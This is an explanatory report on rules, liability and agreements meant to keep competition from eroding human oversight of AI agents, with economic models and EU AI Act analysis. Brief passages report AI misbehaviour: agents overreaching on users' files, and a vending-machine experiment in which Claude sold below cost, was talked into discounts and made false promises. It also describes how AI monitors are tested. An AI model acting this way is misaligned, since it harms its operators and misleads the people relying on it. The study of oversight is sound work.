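# Rules and agreements to keep human oversight of AI agents from being competed away

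## What human oversight of AI agents involves and why competition erodes it

Human oversight of an AI agent means that a person can understand, monitor, correct or stop what the agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing files, with little step-by-step instruction. Oversight takes time and money, so a firm that keeps its human checks can lose business to a rival that drops them. Rules and agreements that bind all competitors are one way to address this problem, because no firm then loses customers by keeping its checks.

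Agents grew out of the language models behind chatbots. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article, compares the older systems, which produce text on request, to copilots, and agents, which carry out tasks, to autopilots. An agent combines a language model with software that lets it split a goal into steps, store information and use outside tools such as a search engine or a bank's payment interface. For example, an agent that pays supplier invoices reads an invoice that arrives by email, finds the matching purchase order, compares the amounts and instructs the bank to send the money.

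Tools that let agents act have spread quickly. For *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools for agents and sorted them by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it or change something outside itself. The last group, action tools, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, repeat the figure as a share of the tools that agents use, but a downloaded tool may never be used. Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, and Stein had download counts for only about a fifth of the software packages that contain the tools. The figure therefore shows that developers are equipping agents to act, but it doesn't measure how often a person approves the action. Payment tools are still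 a small part of this market, but the number of packages that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

### Approval, live monitoring and audit

People can check the invoice agent before it pays, while it pays, or after it has paid.

Approval beforehand puts a human in the loop, meaning no money leaves until a person agrees. The point where the agent must stop and wait for approval is called a checkpoint, and designers have some freedom in where they put it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the choices in existing products. Some products ask for approval of each action, some ask once for a whole plan, and some coding tools let the agent work freely inside a sealed-off workspace and ask only when it tries to reach outside. For invoices, the equivalent checkpoints would be at every payment, at the weekly payment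 run, or only at payments to a bank account the firm has never used.

Take an invented but ordinary case in which a firm's AI agent pays 10,000 invoices a month for other companies, and a clerk at $30 an hour needs three minutes to compare each invoice with its purchase order. Approving every payment takes 500 hours and costs $15,000, or $1.50 an invoice. An invoice that arrives on Friday evening also waits until Monday, and a supplier's discount for quick payment may lapse by then. The agent could handle 100,000 invoices next month with some extra computing, but approving them would take clerks 5,000 hours, so the firm can grow only as fast as it hires. *Running auto mode in production*, a customer report from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an engineer who no longer approves each step and now runs three or four coding sessions in parallel, checking in when he needs to.

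With live monitoring, a human is "on the loop", meaning that the agent makes payments by itself while someone watches and can intervene. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the watcher may be a person or software. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about $22,000 a month at the clerk's wage. That cost does not rise with every extra invoice, but nobody can follow thousands of payments that leave within seconds, and Kolt expects monitoring to be costly for this reason. The firm must either hold payments for a while, which brings back the delay, or let software pick out the suspicious ones.

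Oversight software also costs money, but the cost has been falling. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's automatic filters for harmful outputs at first added more than 20% to the cost of running a model. The company cut this to about 1% by checking everything lightly and using the expensive analysis only on the few cases that looked risky. People still have to judge the cases that the software flags. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among the staff who handle alerts in cybersecurity, where this arrangement is decades old.

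An audit is the last check and the least expensive, and it doesn't delay any payments. If a clerk spends ten minutes on each of 500 past payments, one in twenty, the work takes 83 hours and adds 25 cents to the cost of an invoice. But by then any money sent to a fraudster is gone, and the audit can only help prevent the next such payment.

Many firms still closely supervise their AI agents. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

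### Why buyers do not pay for a check they cannot see

A careful firm could in principle charge more for real review. Suppose that reviewing each invoice saves the customer $2 in expected fraud and error and costs the firm $1.50. Both sides gain if the customer pays $1.75 for it. But the customer sees only that its invoices get paid. A rival can advertise "human-reviewed payments", employ one clerk to click through them, and produce the same monthly statement until a large fraud slips by. If the customer believes that half of the firms making the promise keep it, the promise is worth $1 to the customer, and the careful firm cannot recover its $1.50. The customer would have to believe that at least three in four firms were honest before paying enough to cover the cost of review. Below that share, careful firms cut the review or leave the market, which reduces the value of the promise further.

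Specialists have a similar difficulty with the largest AI companies. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examined what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about offline monitoring, in which a company searches the records of its agents' work afterwards. Both companies test the method by planting records of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the planted records, but not how many of those pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge from the published information how well either company's monitoring works overall, and the customer of an invoice service usually has much less information.

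### Removed checks and hollow checks

Oversight erosion is the gradual removal of human checks, or their reduction to a formality, because they take time or money. A company might remove a check by letting the invoice agent pay without approval, perhaps below $500 at first, then below $5,000, then for any amount. Developers sometimes plan this from the start. AutoGPT, an early agent that Kolt describes, needed the user's consent for certain actions, and its developers intended to relax the requirement as the project progressed.

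A check is hollow when the procedures still require approval but the reviewer doesn't examine what they approve, as when a clerk approves 400 payments a day without opening the invoices. This is harder to detect than the removal of an approval step, which requires someone to change a setting or policy, because a clerk who reads nothing leaves the same log of approvals as one who reads everything. Any rule that requires only an approval step can fail this way.

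The best figures on both come from coding agents, which ask users for permission before running a command. Users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, but that would not explain why they refused less often later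 in a session.

Reviewers did better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants in the ordinary approval condition let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown, or 40%. Reviewers' decisions seem to depend on what they see. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of single requests. A request often shows a line of code without its effect on the user's files, a recurring complaint in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

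People also tend to remove checks that have become a formality. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports of file trouble, and in 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code for most subscription plans. Each action now goes to an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's test. Business customers who use this mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopt it early may have been faster anyway.

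On these figures, users are safer without the approval step, which weakens the case for making such steps compulsory. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, and the loss of skill in people who only approve both affect how much a required human adds. Oversight can also continue when people approve fewer steps. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users moved from approval to live monitoring, approving fewer individual steps but interrupting the agent more often.

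### Evidence that competition is a cause

Reviewers would tire of checking requests even at a company with no competitors, so fatigue alone doesn't show that competition erodes oversight. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described both fatigue and deadline pressure: they clicked through requests that looked familiar, and they sometimes skipped review when a deadline was close. Competition with a rival may create such a deadline, but a manager may also set one for other reasons.

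Two publications from 2026 address competition directly. The first, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The study ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

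One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", a race among AI developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations carry on as they are, and 7% if companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. That drop is among the largest in the study, but Saeri and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether the experts thought races were easy to control or whether a high figure had more room to fall.

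The ranking also depends on who is asked. When all the experts, whatever their field, named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The severity score came only from people who claimed expertise in the subject, and they may well worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues explain the danger much as in the invoice example: a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden alone, while society at large benefits. But their survey collected opinions about races between developers and did not cover what happens to human checks in a firm that uses agents.

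*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using their governance documents, public statements and press coverage. For each company, Frimpong recorded which ethics structures existed, whether they had authority over decisions, how strong the competitive pressure was, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what happened as a result. All four companies publicly maintained principles and review processes, but the reviewers mostly advised and lacked the authority to change strategic decisions when pressure to launch was high. The evidence includes Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, reported cuts to its ethics teams, and the departure of prominent safety researchers from OpenAI.

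The study is weak evidence that competition eroded oversight. Frimpong worked alone from public sources, without interviews, and chose companies that were under heavy competitive pressure and already had a documented controversy or dispute. Without a company from a less competitive market for comparison, the study could hardly have shown that pressure makes no difference. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet treats the company as a sign that mature governance does not remove the risk. The same finding could as easily suggest that mature governance helps.

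The arithmetic shows a clear incentive to cut oversight, and in the coding data, people stopped checking. Neither study measured whether stronger competition makes this happen sooner or go further.

### The proposal to coordinate

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) argues that firms with rigorous safety procedures will be slower and risk losing to firms without them, and that companies will give AI systems more and more tasks with less and less supervision. Its evidence is mostly industrial history, such as the Boeing crashes that followed a hurried response to Airbus. The paper recommends against fully autonomous AI decision-making because AI systems often give reasonable results but not highly reliable ones. It recommends keeping people in the loop on key decisions so that someone can double-check the irreversible ones, and says the actors involved should "coordinate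 on maintaining these standards in the face of future competitive pressures".

The same chapter recommends regulation that holds all developers to a common standard, on the ground that a company will be more willing to develop safety measures if its competitors must meet the same requirements. Together, the two recommendations amount to a minimum standard of oversight that every competitor must meet. Hendrycks and colleagues do not define a key decision or explain how anyone would tell a real review from a token one. Their one concrete example is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which only a handful of states could ever face, whereas thousands of firms have invoice agents that make small decisions all day.

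Lawmakers can impose a broad legal duty of human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does, or set rules for a single trade, such as minimum crews on trains, aircraft and trucks, or clinician review of medical AI. Rules can also require stricter approval for actions with higher stakes. Where the law sets no minimum, an industry's self-regulatory body, a technical standard or a large buyer's purchasing conditions can set one.

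## When a binding minimum stops a race to the bottom

Whether a firm complies with any of these minimums depends on how much it gains by dropping oversight and how much it stands to lose by breaking the rule. A small game with invented numbers makes this precise.

Suppose two firms use AI agents to pay invoices for other companies, and each decides whether to keep a real human review. Their yearly profits depend on both decisions:

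| | Firm B keeps oversight | Firm B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps oversight** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A drops oversight** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

Firm A earns more by dropping its reviewers, whatever firm B does. If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its reviewers, A earns 7 by dropping its own and 4 by keeping them. B faces the same choice, so both firms drop their reviewers and earn 7 each, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to keep the reviewers doesn't solve it, because each firm still earns 4 more by breaking the promise while the other honours it.

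### Fines, detection and relocation

Suppose the law requires human review, and a regulator catches a firm that drops it with probability q and fines it F, so the expected fine is qF. If its rival complies, a firm earns 14 − qF on average by dropping review and 10 by keeping it, so keeping it pays more only if qF exceeds 4. If the rival has dropped review, the firm earns 7 − qF by dropping it too and 4 by keeping it, so an expected fine above 3 is enough. Keeping review is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does once qF exceeds 4. If the regulator catches one violator in five, q is 0.2 and the fine must exceed 20, which is two years' profit for a firm when both firms comply.

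If weaker enforcement cuts the expected fine to 3.5, a firm earns more by cheating when its rival complies (10.5 rather than 10), but more by complying when its rival cheats (4 rather than 3.5). One firm will therefore probably comply and earn 4 while the other cheats and earns 10.5. A rule that exempts one of the two firms leaves the complying firm even further behind, since it still earns 4 while its exempt rival earns 14.

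For human oversight, q is the difficult number because hollow reviews are hard to detect. If a hollow review saves the firm nearly as much as no review, the fine has to be based on the chance of catching a hollow one. If that chance is one in fifty, the fine must exceed 200, even if the regulator catches every firm that has no approval step. Regulators could raise the chance by planting fake invoices among the real ones, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' requests.

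A firm can also escape the rule by moving the work to a place where it doesn't apply. If the move costs m, the firm earns 14 − m against a rival that stays and complies, so moving is more profitable than complying whenever m is below 4, however large the fine. The rule therefore holds only if both qF and m exceed 4. If m is 2, both firms move and earn 5 each, which is less than the 7 they earned with no rule, and still nobody reviews the invoices. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so national regulation could produce competition between regulators instead of more responsible development.

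### When trust is enough

Suppose instead that dropping oversight against a careful rival earns a firm 8, not 14, perhaps because some customers notice and leave. The other numbers stay the same. Firm A now does best by matching B. If B keeps its reviewers, A earns 10 by keeping its own and 8 by dropping them. If B drops its reviewers, A earns 7 by doing the same and 4 by keeping its own. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both firms may keep their reviewers or both may drop them, and either outcome can last. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

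Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping its oversight. A then earns 10p + 4(1 − p) on average by keeping its own oversight and 8p + 7(1 − p) by dropping it, so keeping it is better when p is above 0.6. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough, because even a firm that is certain its rival will keep oversight earns 14 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it.

In an assurance game, firms may need only good information about one another. Shared audit results or a public commitment that outsiders can check could raise p above 0.6 without any fine. A law still helps, and it can be milder. An expected fine of 1 lowers the required p from 0.6 to 0.4, and an expected fine above 3 makes trust unnecessary.

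Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, use the same comparison for AI developers that might cut safety work to release sooner. A company has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the others more, expects more from mutual cooperation, would lose less by cooperating alone, would gain less by exploiting the others, or would suffer more if everyone defected. A fine reduces the gain from exploiting others and makes mutual defection worse. A customer that pays extra for proven review reduces the loss from cooperating alone by raising the careful firm's payoff of 4. Askell and colleagues add that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but a change that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

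Repeated dealings can make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. Suppose each invoice firm keeps its reviewers as long as the other does, and otherwise drops them for good. A firm that cheats gains 4 this year and loses 3 in every later year. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values next year's profit at more than about 57% of this year's, and most established firms do. But the threat works only if each firm can tell when the other has stopped reviewing. Askell and colleagues concede that their analysis assumes companies understand each other's actions perfectly, when in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. They also think that very rapid AI progress would make the race more like a single round, weakening the threat of retaliation.

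### The race between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity (e) is how much the teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

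If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (full safety). When μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams raises them to full safety.

Because all five teams have cut safety equally, each still wins one time in five, as it would if all had kept full safety. A minimum that bound every team would reduce the danger without changing any team's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues don't model such a minimum, but they do suggest agreements, trust-building and mergers between teams as ways to move away from the dangerous outcome.

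Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the two-team example above rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows the other's capability. The leader then knows how close the runner-up is, and in a close race it cuts safety to stay ahead. This is consistent with the assurance game, where firms learn about each other's oversight rather than their progress. But it suggests that a disclosure rule should focus on how companies check their systems and reveal as little as possible about how far along they are.

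The model describes one race with one winner, so its percentages don't apply to invoice firms that share a market and compete every month. Even for developers, the argument depends on there being an advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies which enter a market later often do better because they can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes, and this weakens the pressure to cut safety. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of safety failures.

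### Minimum standards for quality that buyers cannot see

The game takes the firms' profits as given. Economists who study minimum quality standards have asked where such profits come from, and the answer depends largely on whether buyers can observe the quality of what they buy.

The customer who can't tell a real invoice review from a fake one faces a problem that Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Using the example of used cars, he showed that good products can disappear from the market when buyers can't judge quality. Leland extended the analysis in 1979 to ask whether a minimum standard, such as a licence to practise medicine, would help. The blog Healthcare Economist explains the model with sellers who range in quality from 0 to 1. Better sellers need a higher price to stay because they could earn more elsewhere. Buyers can't tell sellers apart, so all sellers get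 the same price, which reflects average quality. If only sellers up to 0.6 stay at that price, average quality is 0.3. A minimum of 0.2 excludes the worst of these sellers and raises the average to 0.4. Buyers will then pay more, which can draw better sellers back.

The minimum also removes the cheapest sellers, which makes the service scarcer. In Leland's model, a low minimum is better than none, but a high one can do more harm than good. A minimum helps most where buyers care a lot about quality, where they would buy nearly as much at a higher price, and where better quality costs little to supply. Invoice payment fits the first two conditions fairly well, since fraud is expensive and suppliers have to be paid. It fits the third badly if real review costs $1.50 an invoice. Leland also expected an industry that sets its own minimum to set it too high, whereas people who distrust self-regulation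 usually fear it will be too low.

Metzger later agreed, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, that markets with hidden quality tend to become lemons markets, but found that a minimum standard may or may not benefit society. Leland had assumed that better sellers give up more by staying in the market. If they give up less, licensing doesn't always help, so hidden quality alone doesn't justify a minimum standard. Leland thought certification would probably be better where it is feasible, because it informs buyers without banning the cheaper service. For AI agents, certification works only if the buyer suffers the harm. A company that knowingly chooses an unreviewed agent may also be accepting the risk for the people whose data or money the agent handles.

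*Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information* (Chambers and Weiss, 1990) goes further, arguing that where quality is hidden and costly to produce, a minimum is never part of the best feasible policy unless that policy is to close the market. In its example of an orange market, the best policy is for the government to offer growers a menu of quantities and payments. Good growers reveal themselves by accepting a smaller quantity, which growers of cheap oranges would find less profitable. A minimum that bans the worst oranges removes this signal. Few governments would want to set the output and pay of every invoice service, so this policy is not a practical alternative to an oversight rule. But the model also assumes that neither regulators nor courts can verify quality, and where they can't tell a real review from a hollow one, they can't enforce a minimum standard for review.

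### Minimum standards for quality that buyers can see

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) found that when buyers can judge quality, a minimum standard can make all of them better off, even though it takes away some cheap options. The standard forces the low-quality firm to improve, which brings it closer to its high-quality competitor. The competitor already met the standard, but it improves too, to avoid the price war that similar products would cause. It can't fully restore the gap in quality, so price competition still intensifies and prices fall relative to quality. More people buy, and all of them choose better products than before.

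In Ronnen's model, firms compete on price, and the cost of quality doesn't depend on how many units they sell. Software that monitors an agent roughly fits this assumption, because most of its cost is in building it. Paying a clerk to read every invoice doesn't fit, because the cost rises with each invoice, so prices are less likely to fall as Ronnen describes.

The effect of a minimum standard also depends on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) found that even a mild standard reduces total welfare when firms decide how much to sell and let the market set the price. Pezzino obtained a similar result with three firms. Average quality rose, but a country whose market had only domestic firms was worse off overall. An AI service that can serve ten times as many customers by renting more computers probably competes mostly on price. A rule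 that a person must approve every action could change this, because each firm would first have to hire reviewers and could then sell only as much as those reviewers could handle. The rule might therefore move the market away from the conditions in which Ronnen found a benefit.

All these results concern only buyers and sellers. The case for a minimum is stronger when unreviewed agents also harm third parties, as Ronnen points out for safety products.

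### When there is no race to stop

A firm that uses an agent to pay its suppliers bears the losses from any fraud. If human review of an invoice costs $1.50 and prevents $2 in losses, the firm will keep it without any rule. If the review prevents only $1 in losses, the firm will drop it, and is right to do so unless others are harmed. Requiring the review by law would then waste 50 cents per invoice. A fall in human approvals therefore does not by itself show a race to the bottom.

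There is also no race if customers can see oversight and want it. A large client might demand access to the review records and submit unannounced test invoices, and a service that dropped its reviewers would soon lose that client. Smaller customers have to rely on reputation. A firm protects its reputation because a good one lets it charge more in future. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that competition for customers can drive prices down until this premium disappears, and with it the reason to maintain quality that buyers can't see before they purchase. Kranton suggests an industry association that sets quality standards and punishes members who fall short.

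Not every prisoner's dilemma between firms needs solving. Two firms in a price war would both earn more if they stopped, and their profits could match those in the table, but customers benefit from the lower prices. Askell and colleagues use this example to separate harmful races from ordinary competition. Raising both invoice firms' earnings from 7 to 10 justifies a rule only if the lost oversight also protected customers or outsiders, and that protection was worth more than the oversight cost.

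### Human checking as a bottleneck

The gain from dropping oversight may grow as agents improve. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which computing makes agents steadily cheaper while the checking of their work remains limited by human time. A firm hands a task to an agent when the agent costs less than a worker. It has a person check the result only if the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend. In the basic model, the cost of a check is

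w × t / S

where w is the reviewer's wage, t is the time before a mistake comes to light, and S is the reviewers' stock of experience. A wrong payment may surface within weeks, when a supplier complains, but a bad corporate strategy may take years. Firms let agents do the tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to check, and nobody verifies the results.

Experience fades unless people renew it through routine work or simulated practice. As agents take over the routine work, fewer juniors learn the trade, and checking becomes more expensive. In the two-firm game, this would raise the gain from dropping oversight. If that gain rose from 4 to 8, a regulator that catches one violator in five would need a fine above 40 instead of 20, so a fine fixed in law would gradually become less of a deterrent.

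The paper has no data on how fast this happens, and one of its extensions suggests the opposite. If experts' pay rises faster than their experience, each check costs more with a more experienced reviewer, and training more experts would not relieve the bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues also assume that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the agent it checks, so that automated review creates false confidence. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, the automated check stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. But those commands were plainly dangerous, and a shared blind spot would more likely involve mistakes that look correct to both systems.

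The prisoner's dilemma that Catalini and colleagues describe is between countries, each of which fears falling behind the other in AI capability. Firms in their model neglect checking because the tools and knowledge from one firm's checks also help the others, and because each firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. Firms would therefore check too little even if no customer ever left for a cheaper rival. Catalini and colleagues conclude that governments should make firms bear the cost of the risks they create, instead of prescribing how they use AI.

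### Liability as an alternative

Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, changes the same payoffs as a fine. Suppose dropping oversight adds a 2% chance each year of a fraud that costs customers 300, an expected extra harm of 6 a year. If courts always made the firm pay in full, its expected earnings from dropping oversight would fall from 14 to 8 against a careful rival, and from 7 to 1 against a careless one. The firm would keep oversight, since it would then earn 10 against a careful rival and 4 against a careless one.

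If the firm expects to pay for only 40% of the harm, because many victims never discover the fraud or never sue, its expected bill is 2.4 and dropping oversight is profitable again. In this example, keeping oversight is more profitable only if the firm expects to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. A company with assets of 100 can pay at most a third of a loss of 300, whatever a court orders.

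Liability has a clear advantage over a duty to employ reviewers because it gives a firm a reason to prevent losses in the cheapest way, whether that is a person, better software or a limit on what the agent may spend. A clerk who approves everything unread may satisfy an inspector, but does not reduce the compensation the firm owes after a fraud. The advantage shrinks if a firm can escape liability by showing that it followed a reasonable procedure, because a log of unread approvals then becomes useful evidence for the firm.

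The victim also has to know whom to sue. Askell and colleagues expect some harms from AI, such as a general loss of trust in online information, to be too diffuse to trace to one company, and others to exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Catalini and colleagues propose that operators of agents above a certain level of autonomy post financial guarantees in proportion to the harm the agents could do, for example through compulsory insurance. This would help when a company's assets are too small to cover the harm, and an insurer could charge less for an agent with effective oversight. But insurers can't set such prices without standard incident reports and reliable records of what agents did, and regulators would have to require both first. Catalini and colleagues also think that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks from very advanced systems. For harm on that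 scale, a payment afterwards comes too late to be much of a deterrent, so the rule has to apply before the agent acts.

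## Human-oversight duties in general law, from the EU AI Act to workplace rules

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law so far that requires human oversight before an AI system goes into use. It binds every company that sells or uses a covered system in the EU, so in principle it sets a common minimum that could stop companies from competing by cutting oversight. But its oversight duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk, and they do not start until December 2027. Data protection law and a new Californian employment law instead apply the duty to decisions about people, whatever software helped to make them.

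### How a system becomes high-risk

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two routes into the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The first, through product law, covers an AI system that is a regulated product (such as a medical device) or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. The second depends on the system's intended use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. It names particular uses within each area, so timetable software is not high-risk merely because a school uses it.

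The intended use is the one the provider states. (A provider develops an AI system or places it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.) A provider can also decide for itself that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment, but it must document this judgement. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, never qualifies for this exception.

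### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, values this list because it specifies what oversight consists of, instead of treating a human as either present or absent.

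Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A person therefore doesn't have to approve every action, and it can be enough to have a human on the loop, who monitors the system and is able to intervene. The provider may build the safeguards into the system or tell the deployer which ones to put in place.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if the system appears to present a serious risk. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them.

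Article 26 requires overseers to have "authority", so a reviewer who can see that a result is wrong but can't change it doesn't qualify. However, the article doesn't set a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case. A company could appoint one well-trained overseer for any number of decisions and argue that it had complied, though a regulator or court might take a stricter view.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the right competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This puts humans in the loop, and the system's logs must identify who checked the match. But EU or national law can waive the separate confirmation for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would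 be disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

A provider or deployer that breaks these duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an employer with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. If that employer saved €300,000 a year by making its reviews a formality, a 1% yearly chance of the maximum fine would cancel the saving, but a €1 million fine would need a 30% chance to do so. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. A saving of €30,000 would be worth that risk unless regulators caught at least half of offenders.

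### A hiring agent and a travel agent

Suppose a company receives 5,000 job applications a month, and its AI agent ranks the candidates and rejects the lowest 4,000. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates as high-risk. Because the agent also profiles people, its provider can't claim the exception to that classification. The provider would have to give the recruiter enough information to understand a ranking and a way to reinstate a rejected candidate. The employer would need a recruiter with the training and authority to reinstate candidates.

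The recruiter might read 100 of the 4,000 rejections each week and pause the agent if several looked wrong. Nobody would have to approve every rejection. Whether this sampling is enough for a system that decides who gets an interview will depend on how regulators interpret "effective" and on technical standards that are overdue.

Another agent uses a company card to book flights and hotels for staff. Travel is not one of the eight areas, and the agent is not part of a regulated product, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply to it. If it bought thirty non-refundable tickets to a cancelled conference, the Act would not have required that anyone be able to stop it. The articles also don't cover the agent that pays invoices or most coding agents, although the pressure to drop approval is easiest to see with these agents.

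Gardhouse and colleagues likewise find that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They open with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine, another use that Annex III doesn't list as high-risk. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and let employees talk it into discounts. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

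Annex III of the EU AI Act sorts systems by the area of life they affect, so an agent isn't included just because it can do something damaging or irreversible. This gap matters most when an agent handles other people's money or data, because the company that chose the agent may not bear the loss.

General-purpose agents make the two examples harder to separate. An office manager might ask the travel agent, which can also read documents, to shortlist applicants for a vacancy. Under the Act, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. One typed request would then make the employer responsible for the design of software that it did not build and probably can't alter, and an inspector might never hear about the request.

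### Why the Act fits agents badly

That example illustrates a wider criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues, who argue that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided neatly between the companies involved. But an agent can gain a new tool after it goes into use, and with it new ways to cause harm. The developer of the underlying model knows most about how the model behaves, the company that builds the agent knows which tools it can use, and the deployer knows what work it does. The Act relies on these companies to inform one another, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in what each knows.

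The power to override an output also suits some systems better than others. A recruiter can reverse an AI tool's rejection of a candidate. But the vending machine's failure was a month of bad prices, needless discounts and false statements, including a promise to deliver products in person. An overseer could have reversed any one sale and still missed the pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

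Better drafting alone seems unlikely to fix this. If regulators read "effective oversight" strictly, they may remove the independence that customers pay for in an agent. If they read it loosely, the overseer may be able to stop the agent but not know when to do so. Peter Cihon discussed enforcing oversight rules against agents in *Chilling Autonomy* in 2024, when companies used agents far less than they do now.

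The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run. Developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and can use a voluntary code of practice as guidance. These duties cover the model behind an AI travel agent even though the agent itself is not high-risk, but they don't require the company using the agent to have anyone monitor it.

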